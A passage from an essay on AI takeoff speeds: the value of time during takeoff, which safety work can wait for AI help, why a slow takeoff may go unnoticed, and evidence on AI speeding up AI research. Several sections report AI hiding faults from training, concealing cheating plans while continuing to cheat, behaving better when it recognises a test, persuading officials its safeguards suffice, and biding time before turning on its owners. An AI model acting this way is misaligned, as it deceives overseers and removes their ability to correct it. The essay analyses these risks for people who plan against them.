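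Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied to Addison that the "alignment tax", the extra time and computing power that alignment requires, matters at any takeoff speed. Companies might well agree to 1% more training time, but they are much less likely to agree to a hundred times as much computing power and three more years of tests. Reducing what a demanding method requires therefore looks like good early work for a slow takeoff, since it can lead companies to use by default a method they would otherwise skip.

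Shlegeris's argument assumes that the work companies do on weaker systems will also help with stronger ones. A reply to his post questioned this with the example of a hypothetical developer who makes a self-driving car behave by adding 1,001 separate patches, one of which gives the car a slight preference for looking at street signs. These patches would be useless for any other system. If most industrial safety work is like this, a slow takeoff could produce an enormous amount of it and make little progress on the central problem. Another reply added that companies will train systems to hide their problems.

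The advice to look for what others will miss still holds under both replies, which suggest that others will miss more than Shlegeris expected. As the car example shows, one way to look for it is to ask whether each method would still work on a different and more capable system.

### Whether time during takeoff is worth more

If later work is so much better, it might make sense to give up some time now for a longer takeoff. OpenAI's strategy relies partly on this idea, according to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Two people outside OpenAI wrote this post in 2023 to reconstruct the company's reasoning, and neither was fully convinced by it.

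According to the post, time during takeoff is worth more than time before it for several kinds of work. Safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them. Governments often regulate in response to events, and they would have real systems to respond to. The public would learn to use AI well and to resist its harmful effects.

One commenter put a number on the claim for alignment research, saying that time in takeoff is ten times as valuable as time beforehand. The commenter thought the field had been essentially stuck before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and that some early assumptions had turned out wrong. If the figure is right, bringing human-level AI forward by 24 months pays off for this research as long as it makes takeoff more than 2.4 months longer. But the ratio may be very different for other work:

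| Kind of work | Value of a month in takeoff, compared with a month before | Extra months of takeoff needed to make up for 24 lost months |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment experiments | 10 (the commenter's figure) | 2.4 |
| Negotiating a treaty | 2 (assumed) | 12 |
| Teaching officials how AI works | 1 (assumed) | 24 |

A trade that helps researchers could therefore hurt diplomats.

Another commenter on the post applied the same reasoning to a pause in AI development. A pause gives people more time with today's level of AI but somewhat less time at a higher level, because chips keep improving during the pause and developers then progress faster. The commenter roughly guessed that people would gain six months now and lose three later. If a later month is worth twice as much as a month now, the pause breaks even. If it is worth ten times as much, the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent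 of 30.

These calculations assume that people can make the trade. A critic of the post objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. The post also concedes that a late arrival followed by the same slow takeoff would be safer still. Its case for haste therefore depends on the doubtful claim that early arrival makes takeoff slower.

The case for later work doesn't depend on that claim. Even someone who would never speed AI up can expect researchers to achieve more per month once powerful systems exist, partly because AI could do much of the research. The post describes a chain in which each generation of AI helps align the next. This would work only if progress came in small enough steps and safety research were much easier for people to check than to do.

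But AI would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. Suppose it makes both that research and safety research three times as fast. Progress that would have taken six years then takes two, so researchers finish the same amount of safety work before the dangerous system arrives as they would have without AI's help. People also have only two years, instead of six, to check the results and decide what to do.

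A company gains from AI labour only if it puts more of it into safety than into capabilities. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for a responsible AI company, uses this reasoning to recommend pausing late, when the company has better AI to help with its safety work. If AI triples the speed of research, a company that stops improving its AI for six months and keeps it working on safety gets eighteen months' worth of research, compared with six if it had paused before AI could help. But the company has to stop in time and be willing to let its rivals catch up.

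### Work that needs years

More researchers and better tools can't always make up for lost time. A reply to Shlegeris argued that if takeoff lasts *N* years and safety research takes *N* + 1, the result is bad even if *N* is large.

Suppose takeoff lasts six years. Researchers need four years to complete steps that have to happen in order, and the industry then needs three years to test the result and build it into its systems. If everyone starts when takeoff begins, they finish a year too late, and hiring ten thousand more people doesn't help. If a small team does the first year of research before takeoff, the project finishes on time, even though that team's work may be a tiny fraction of the total. The logarithmic model used earlier for the neglect argument can't show this, because it includes only the amount of work people do, not the order in which they do it.

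Ideas also take time to spread. The reply pointed out that scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics, and that good textbooks take time to write. In his answer to Addison, Byrnes wrote that getting all the relevant developers to agree on the best safety practices could add years or even decades. He thought a hundred-year takeoff would be slow enough. Ten years might be enough if somebody immediately discovered a cheap, simple solution that scales, but he thought it much more likely that people would need to start earlier.

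He also argued that some choices have to be made early. He had counted about a dozen research programmes that might lead to human-level AI. If one of them is much safer than the rest, it would help to fund that one and hold back the others, but only while the others are far from success. Once somebody has published the code for a nearly finished system, no one can stop people from improving it. If safe AI turned out to be impossible, a global ban would be most likely to succeed while nobody was close to building human-level AI.

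The length of a takeoff may also be a poor guide to how many of its years are useful. In one forum discussion of a possible route to dangerous AI, a participant thought that once the field was paying that route a great deal of attention, there might be only a couple of years, or even none, before it could produce a system nobody could control. This person found ten years implausibly long.

These replies are more convincing about adoption than about research. Ord's doubt about serial depth still applies, because if a chain of research needs only a couple of years, a ten-year takeoff has room for it. And if the small team studies the wrong kind of AI, its early year of work doesn't help. But laws, technical standards and trust between governments take years for reasons that have little to do with how hard the research is, and much of the groundwork for them is useful whichever kind of AI arrives.

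### What can wait for AI help

If AI will soon do a great deal of research, some of today's work is hardly worth doing. In their 2025 paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that some tasks can wait, but they reject the extreme view that people should work only on alignment. The argument for that view is that superintelligence will either take over, in which case no other preparation matters, or be aligned, in which case it can solve every other problem.

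Forethought's example of work that can wait is the search for new drugs. Suppose a team can examine 1,000 candidate molecules a year, and in three years AI will examine a million a year. By then the team will have examined 3,000, which the AI could do in a little over a day. The team's work matters only for what it finds in the meantime. But Forethought expects AI to speed up drug development less than mathematics, because drug development depends on slow experiments. So it might be worth building the capacity to test candidates now, even though the search for them can wait.

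An agreement to share power can't wait in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could in principle make a binding promise that whichever first develops superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of everything. Suppose, for simplicity, that the value a country places on its share is the square root of that share, so that going from nothing to 20% matters much more than going from 80% to 100%. Under the deal the winner keeps 80% and the loser gets 20%, and without it the winner takes everything.

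| A country's chance of winning | Expected value with the deal | Expected value without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 1.00 |

When both countries are equally likely to reach superintelligence first, both want the deal. Once one country's chance passes about 81%, it does better by refusing. The opportunity for a deal therefore disappears before anyone has superintelligence, as soon as it is fairly clear who will get there first. AI may eventually provide better ways to verify and enforce treaties, as Forethought expects, but by then the leading country may no longer want a treaty.

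MacAskill and Moorhouse give several other reasons not to wait. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how large their drone armies become. Officials who will make decisions during an intelligence explosion need time to learn about AI, and many of them will already be in office when it begins. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. Later, more capable AI would not help, because the same group would control it.

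*Which questions can't we punt?* recommends a stricter rule for research on AI strategy, which is to postpone questions about the later stages of the transition unless there is a specific reason to answer them now. It says researchers should study how today's checks and balances might fail, and how misaligned AI could be dangerous before it is superintelligent. It would mostly leave detailed legal systems for superintelligent agents to people who will have AI to help them. The essay would also postpone much of the work on aligning superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's warning about how long alignment might take.

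It also says that deciding how to divide up distant galaxies can wait. Forethought lists space governance among the problems that need early work, because it expects major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. The two positions are compatible, because a treaty signed next year could affect who gets to divide up the galaxies, even if the division itself can be decided much later.

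People should perhaps answer some questions themselves even if AI could answer them. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, a related forum post, distinguishes questions that AI can answer well and safely from questions that humans ought to answer. How to share power after an intelligence explosion may be a question for humans, and they would need time to discuss it.

Even when a question looks easy to postpone, the help may not arrive in time. A commenter on *Which questions can’t we punt?* worked out how much this matters. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than a hundred times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the answer, the value of working on it now falls only by about half. With the same logarithmic returns as in the neglect argument, it follows that for equally important topics:

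work to do now = chance that the help doesn't come in time × work the topic would otherwise deserve

A topic that would otherwise deserve 100 researcher-years should still get 50 if there is a 50% chance that AI help will arrive, and 10 if the chance is 90%. The commenter thought it was hard to be more than 90% sure, because AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at strategy, or the people who need it might not have access. One of the essay's writers replied that 90% was not so hard to reach for some questions. For example, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would be much better at thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon.

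This probability depends heavily on takeoff speed. The essay assumes that small transformations will usually come before big ones, except in very fast takeoffs, where superintelligence could arrive before the extra research capacity does. If AI that can do good safety research appears in March and a system nobody can control appears in May, researchers have two months to learn to use the research AI before they need the answers. If the gap is five years, postponing most technical questions does little harm.

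## The case that a slow takeoff can still go unnoticed

Anyone who postpones work assumes that people will recognize when it is time to do it. In a ten-year takeoff, weaker AI would change people's lives before the most dangerous systems arrived, so they would almost certainly notice AI, but they might not notice how close they were to losing control of it. In that case, the extra years would help them little. This could happen because economic figures change too late, because companies remove only the faults they can see, because the fastest progress happens in private, or because too much else is changing at the same time.

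### Growth figures may move too late

Economic growth is an obvious thing to watch because governments already measure it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that growth might speed up only after the point of no return, which he thought of more as a gradual loss of influence than a single day. He claimed only that this order of events is reasonably likely.

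His argument rests on two delays. Some AI capabilities will raise world output, but only after a delay. Some capabilities, perhaps different ones, will take people past the point of no return, also after a delay. Growth is a useful warning only if output responds early enough. Suppose AI that could transform the economy appears at the start of 2030, and AI that could end human control appears a year later:

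| Delay before output accelerates | Delay before the point of no return | Warning from growth figures |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | None |
| 5 years | 6 months | None (growth moves 3.5 years too late) |

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why economic output might take longer to accelerate. To replace most workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction. Companies also have to design and test products, build factories and compete with established firms before the world economy speeds up. Conquest can be quicker, and he gives the example of Cortés, who took Mexico in two years. In a cold war, governments might also keep the best AI off the market.

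An AI whose safety training had failed might not need to conquer anybody if it could persuade the authorities that the training had worked and that people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Kokotajlo expected many respected people to be saying this already, so the AI would only have to support them. People could also use AI persuasion tools on each other until society found it much harder to agree on what the danger was, and none of this would show up in growth figures.

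GDP can also fail to reflect changes in the economy itself. A commenter on Rob Wiblin's podcast interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed out that there is far more AI-generated video than ten years ago, but it adds almost nothing to GDP because it costs so little. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) warns that GDP may also be a poor guide to when particular technologies arrive, including bioweapons. A laboratory needs only one dangerous pathogen, and making it would barely affect GDP.

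Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution began only around 1760, and world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. A commenter objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the history supported his argument less than he had thought.

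But the commenter's figures don't show that anyone would have recognised the change in time. In the commenter's modern version of the history, American output doubles in 15 years and then again in 7, and an observer isn't convinced that a new era has begun until the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo suggested that economists could respectably attribute the growth to recovery and noise until about the fifth of those seven years, so the signal could be in the data for years while sensible people explained it away.

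The best reply to Kokotajlo is that AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies. In a later review of his post, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected output to accelerate first. AI products take much less time to develop, so companies could use a new system across the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Erdil and Barnett, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, give another reason to expect early growth. Researchers must act independently, work with more than text and keep track of long projects. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so it should be able to transform the economy around when it can take over research.

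This reply gives a reason to think the gap between the two sets of capabilities is smaller, but it doesn't show that employers will be quick to use them. The gains from electricity took 40 years to appear, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, and those from computers reached the productivity statistics only in the mid-1990s. Even if AI spreads ten times as fast as electricity did, its gains would take four years to appear, and a single company or government could cause the disaster in that time. Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason not to wait for growth figures, but it is much weaker as a prediction that the point of no return will come first, because nobody has measured either delay.

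### What to watch besides growth

Kokotajlo proposed judging takeoff speed by conditions before the first possible point of no return, rather than by growth. He asks whether people have seen smaller failures they can learn from, whether the important AI systems differ from each other rather than being copies of one model, and whether many more people are worried. He also asks whether many projects are making progress rather than only a few, and how strange the world has already become. The more these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff is in his sense. They are hard to measure, but he preferred a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, likewise calls "fast" and "slow" takeoff unclear concepts and would like debates about AI safety to rely on them less.

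Kokotajlo describes two futures in which growth is misleading. In one, profitable AI products and a series of failures have already alarmed everybody, but new products take years to spread. World economic growth then goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. By Christiano's test, this is a fast takeoff, although people had plenty of warning.

In the other, a government takes over its country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI persuades officials that their safeguards are good enough, and people soon pass the point of no return. Because the AI is expensive and short of computing power, the economy speeds up only gradually afterwards. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, and an official watching the growth figures might think there were still years to act.

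Kokotajlo thought the share prices of AI companies were a significantly better guide than world output, though still not a great one. Investors can react to a new capability before customers have bought anything. But a rising share price shows only that investors expect profits, not whether the company can control what it is building.

### Training may remove only the faults people can see

Even without a signal from the economy, people might learn about the danger from AI's mistakes. Shlegeris expected that in a slow takeoff, many alignment problems would appear first in weaker systems. In the leading reply to his post, a commenter agreed that the problems would appear, but predicted that developers would train their systems to hide them, so the risk of takeover would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022.

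The reply refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program, and it can't. The user gives it a low rating if it admits this, but a high one if it writes code that passes a quick check and fails a week later. Training on these ratings rewards the model for hiding its failure. The company has little reason to look for hidden problems, because customers don't notice them.

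Shlegeris answered that people who use AI all the time would notice when it was slightly misaligned. For example, he thought most machine-learning researchers would agree that Facebook's news feed pursued clicks in a way people disliked, and that they knew this largely from using it. He also expected small AI catastrophes to make the risk more obvious. He thought seeing something happen often persuades people when argument hasn't. More people had become worried about AI takeover over the previous five years, he said, because they had seen AI do impressive things, even though they wouldn't have called those things impossible beforehand.

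The critic replied that Shlegeris had stopped too early. Unhappy users are bad for business, so Facebook had moved to a measure that depended less on clicks. Echo chambers, where people see only what they agree with, were harder to notice because each user liked their own feed. But people could see what the feeds did to everyone else, and Facebook came under pressure over this too. The critic worried most about harms that nobody notices, or that nobody traces back to the feed. No example was widely recognised, and the critic didn't expect one soon, because a harm that people recognised would no longer be hidden.

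The argument is difficult to test, since its supporters can treat a lack of examples as what they expected. But it can hold even if training improves AI. Suppose a model has 60 faults that users can see and 40 that they can't. The developer removes 50 of the visible ones and accidentally teaches the model to hide the other 10. The model is better, because it now has 50 faults instead of 100, but users see none of them and could easily trust it more than they should.

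Experiments from 2025 suggest that training can remove misbehaviour but can also hide it. In one set of tests, researchers penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on its tasks. The model learned to leave the plans out but often kept cheating. Other training greatly reduced deceptive behaviour, but models also behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

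People also check a system less once it has become reliable. A 2020 forum post on takeoff speeds and bad outcomes gives the example of someone who never checks a calculator's arithmetic by hand, because the calculator is much less likely to be wrong than they are. That person would miss an AI calculator's occasional subtle errors. According to the post, people may come to treat AI like nuclear power, as something that needs extensive safety measures, perhaps after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. But the post argues that gradual adoption is more likely to make warnings look alarmist, because each more capable system that causes no catastrophe seems to show that the next one will be fine.

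Shlegeris is probably right that most people will learn that AI isn't perfectly aligned. Someone whose chatbot flatters them already has some evidence of this. But knowing this is very different from believing that a system which has behaved well for three years might turn against its owners. The critic's argument is strongest for this kind of danger, because an AI waiting for a better opportunity would give users nothing to complain about.

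### Progress may speed up inside companies first

People outside an AI company judge its progress mostly by what it releases. If AI starts to speed up the company's research, the same delay before release hides much more progress. Suppose the best public model is always six months behind the best one inside the company:

| Speed of research inside the company | Progress the public hasn't seen, in months at the old speed |
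|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 |
| 3 times as fast | 18 |
| 10 times as fast | 60 |

Cotra and Piper's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* describes an extreme case in which a company could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold once it has AI that can fully replace its employees. If these AI workers did AI research, they might develop vastly superhuman systems in less than a year. A company that released one major model a year could make most of this progress between two releases.

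In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra explains why smooth progress in AI could look sudden from outside. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. On the fast view, AI then improves itself within months, while physical technology barely changes. After that, centuries' worth of new inventions arrive in months or even days. AI's abilities would have grown rapidly but smoothly the whole time, so staff at the AI company could have followed the progress, even though everyone else saw a sudden change.

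On the slow view she describes, AI can't improve itself this quickly until machines can also do the physical work, including making chips. If so, outsiders would see physical changes before AI could do all of a scientist's thinking. Hidden acceleration is therefore a greater worry if better software alone is enough for such rapid improvement. But a slow takeoff could still end with a few months of hidden acceleration.

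Cotra now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In her interview with Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, she discussed a remedy. Companies were publishing test scores when they released a model, but she wanted them to publish their best internal scores at fixed intervals, such as every three months, because a system could be dangerous without leaving the company. She also wanted to know what share of the changes to a company's code were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. The need for human approval limits how fast the work can go, so a rise in this share would show that the limit was disappearing.

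She doubted that test scores alone would lead anybody to sound the alarm, because researchers write a harder test once models reach the top of the current one. A company making discoveries faster than before would be much clearer evidence, but she called it a very late signal. It might leave little time to act, because she thought the window between automated AI research and uncontrollably powerful AI could be a year or less.

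Companies are reluctant to share this information because it could help competitors or damage their reputation. Sarma and colleagues add that no company wants to be the only one publishing. They suggest that planners who expect human-level AI to be far off should reconsider if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. But outsiders can't reliably tell from indirect signs when that happens, so planners need the companies' internal figures, which some companies have since begun to publish.

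Secrecy would also cost the companies money. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will create much more value by automating work across the whole economy than by automating research alone. A company that keeps its best system to itself gives up some of that value, and a rival may release something similar. This makes long secrecy unlikely, but even a few months could hide a lot of progress. If research had become ten times as fast, holding a model back for three months would hide as much progress as used to take two and a half years.

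If only senior officials knew about the acceleration, they would be under little public pressure to act. Cotra thought publication might be essential, because a small government agency couldn't interpret the evidence fast enough or convince enough people that the danger was real.

### Change may outrun the plans

A slow takeoff that everybody can see may still be too fast for laws and institutions. On the slow view in Cotra's 2026 post, the world goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. If technology advanced ten years in each calendar year, a law that took three years to draft and pass would come into force in a world thirty years ahead of the one its drafters studied, like rules written in 1995 for the internet of 2025.

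The 2020 forum post on bad outcomes describes how upheaval could ruin plans that once looked sound. AI might cause mass unemployment well before it became superhuman, and mass unemployment has often led to unrest. Some people link the Arab Spring to high youth unemployment. An AI safety institute could lose its budget in such a crisis, or the government that created it could fall. Laws that survived might also become ineffective. For example, a law requiring an employee to review every important AI decision would do little at a company with hardly any employees left.

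The post therefore favours more foundational work, because people who have thought about the problems could still suggest solutions after the upheaval. The engineer might do better to teach ten officials how to judge whether an AI system is dangerous than to help them write detailed rules for today's systems. The officials could then change their advice as AI changes, as long as some of them still have influence.

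A slow takeoff would also bring many of the other problems that Forethought wants people to prepare for, and these would compete for attention with the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose a parliament spends ten days a year on AI, five of them on that risk. Ten years later it spends fifty days a year on AI, but unemployment, fraud and autonomous weapons take up 95% of that time, which leaves two and a half days for the risk of losing control.

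Researchers may also not know when to stop and check for danger. Before the first nuclear test, scientists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and physicists later examined fears about experiments at CERN. The 2020 post points out that both cases had a definite threshold to cross. With AI that improves a little at a time, researchers may take each small step without evaluating the risk again. By the time the danger is clear, society may depend on AI so heavily that few people are willing to give it up.

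The same post still concludes that a slow takeoff is safer on the whole. Engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a problem early, and governments have more time to take control of a project that looks dangerous. But these advantages depend on competent institutions, which a decade of upheaval could weaken. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all and think AI will at most keep growth near its usual 2% a year. If they are right, today's laws should stay useful for much longer.

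### What would cast doubt on these claims

The claim that economic growth accelerates too late would look doubtful if several industries showed clear gains within months of AI becoming able to do their work. Kokotajlo used "acceleration" to mean growth of about 9% a year or more. If the world reached that rate while governments could still shut down or restrict any AI system, he would have been wrong about the order of events, at least for the AI of that time.

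A developer could test whether training hides faults by trying to train out a known fault, then having independent auditors search for it with methods not used in the training. If they rarely found it, even in much more capable models, the critic's argument would be much weaker. Fewer user complaints wouldn't be evidence either way, because Shlegeris and his critic would both expect them.

Outside forecasters could test whether acceleration inside companies is going unnoticed by recording their estimates of a company's best internal scores before it disclosed them. If the estimates were usually close, and stayed close as AI did more of the research, the public picture wouldn't be badly out of date. It would also be reassuring if a company's systems improved no faster after AI took over most of its research.

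Researchers could use old laws to test whether rapid change makes plans obsolete. If rules from before a period of rapid change still covered the most powerful systems three years later, and officials still enforced them, early policy work would look much more durable than the 2020 post suggested. To find out whether other crises were crowding out attention to the risk of losing control, researchers would have to count the money and hours that governments spent on that risk specifically, because both could fall even as general concern about AI rose.

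## How much warning there has been so far

By late 2026, AI had changed the companies that build it much more than the wider economy. People inside those companies could see AI speeding up its own development, but someone watching only economic growth figures would have noticed almost nothing.

### An economy that has barely changed

Christiano expected the world to be in upheaval before the most powerful AI arrived. He thought AI that could raise economic growth to, say, 50% a year would probably appear years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

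AI has so far added little to measured output, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at METR and several universities. It cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine out of ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. By comparison, an economy that doubles in four years, as in Christiano's slow takeoff, grows by 68% in three.

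Output figures leave out some of AI's benefits. Researchers tested how much money people would want in exchange for giving up AI chatbots, and estimated that the benefit to users was much larger than the companies' revenue. Even with that benefit included, the effect of chatbots is still far smaller than the upheaval Christiano described.

Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Growth has sped up partly because Anthropic, which has been growing tenfold a year, makes up an increasing share of the total, while OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year.

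The table uses the simple model described earlier, which adds AI output to human output. It assumes that human output grows by 3% a year and that AI output keeps growing at one of Todd's rates.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth of world output over the previous four years | Christiano's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 0.81 | 102% | Slow, but only just |
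| 4.7-fold | 0.36 | 53% | Fast |
| 8-fold | 0.16 | 31% | Fast |

The table shows how little warning there might be in economic data, though revenue is only a rough proxy for AI output and eightfold growth may not last. If AI output were a thousandth of human output today and grew eightfold a year, the first one-year doubling of combined output would begin in about two and a half years. Eighteen months from now, AI would still produce only about 2% as much as people do.

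Some people expected this pattern. In 2024, a commenter on an AI forum offered to bet at 2:1 that Christiano's central predictions would turn out false, though they said they weren't very confident. They argued that companies were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value, and that automated AI research would widen the gap. They also conceded that AI had improved more smoothly than expected.

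In 2025, another commenter drew a similar conclusion. Someone in the discussion had suggested that takeoff had already begun, since AI was better than most people in some areas and was making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The commenter replied that the world was clearly not yet transformed in Christiano's sense, so anyone who thought takeoff had begun, or would begin soon, should call it "fast". The commenter did not hold either view.

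If takeoff begins in the next year or two, it will have begun before weaker AI changed the economy, so it will count as fast under the definition used here, however long it lasts. But if the most powerful systems are still fifteen years away, the economy has plenty of time to change first, and Christiano could still win the bet.

### AI's share of AI research

The change is much easier to see inside the AI companies. Anthropic has reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reported that the share of its research and development led by AI, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from about 1% or less in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings of who led the work.

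The second figure alone isn't evidence of a dramatic speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the company would be about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace.

In a later outside investigation, METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result was that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, that year's progress would have taken the company about two years.

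METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though this figure is very uncertain. If the pace went from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and other changes for the remaining 0.2. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause.

This can be true even though AI leads only 26% of the work. Anthropic's researchers told METR that progress came mainly from people working with AI's help, which that figure doesn't count. An engineer who uses AI to test four ideas a day instead of one speeds up the research, even if she makes every important decision herself. METR also saw signs that AI working alone would soon play a larger part.

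Staff gave much higher numbers in informal polls, where those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If a programmer finishes her code in an hour instead of a day but then waits a week for computing power to test it, she can honestly report a large gain even though the project finishes only slightly sooner.

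Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's other cautions. The true change in pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look better. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

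Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but defended the removals, saying the details could help other companies go faster.

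The public record was also out of date. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in the documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. In METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk. But they thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the public first heard about it nearly four months later.

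### How close the feedback is to sustaining itself

A company can double its pace with AI's help without setting off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which progress would keep speeding up even if the company added no more researchers, chips or other outside inputs. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and in their basic model it requires:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI's ability > 1

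They set the first factor at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure the third using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points. The second factor is the hardest to measure, so they calculate how large it would have to be, and find that each point on the index would need to make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

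If a team makes its algorithms 1% more efficient, the resulting AI is 0.065 points better, which makes research about 0.6% more productive and eventually yields another 0.6% of efficiency. The next round adds about 0.3%, and each later round adds less. If each point made research 15% more productive, every round would be as large as the one before, and above 15% the rounds would grow.

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still greatly speed up progress at a company that keeps expanding. If new staff and chips alone would make algorithms 10% better, and every gain leads to another half as large, then the 10% leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20%. This doubles the pace of progress, but progress would slow down if the company stopped expanding. METR's finding at Anthropic is therefore compatible with feedback this weak.

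The threshold depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times for all parts of AI development together. Using that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the current 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year. If effort grew fivefold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore can't reliably show whether the companies are above or below the threshold. It is more useful to know that the 9% appears to be rising.

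Even a real acceleration could stall. Suppose training an AI takes two steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI researchers cut the first step to almost nothing but can't improve the second, the total computing power needed falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, so progress could also speed up in programming and mathematics without spreading to most of the economy.

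METR's November update to its tests provides some evidence of this unevenness. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test for an AI system is part of AI research, so weak judgment could hold back the feedback loop as well as the wider economy.

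### What might follow full automation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue for taking an explosion seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They accept that AI's contribution to research hasn't yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They mostly examine what would happen once AI did all of the research.

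First, the research workforce would become much larger. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) per day. In one test, a model used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes that AI able to match top researchers would cost no more to run than today's systems.

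Whether this workforce would keep speeding up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the paper, progress accelerates if a quantity called *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. Historical data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9.

Chan and colleagues then average the estimates and work out the timing, assuming that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, about the recent rate, and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Working through their calculation gives the following pace of progress.

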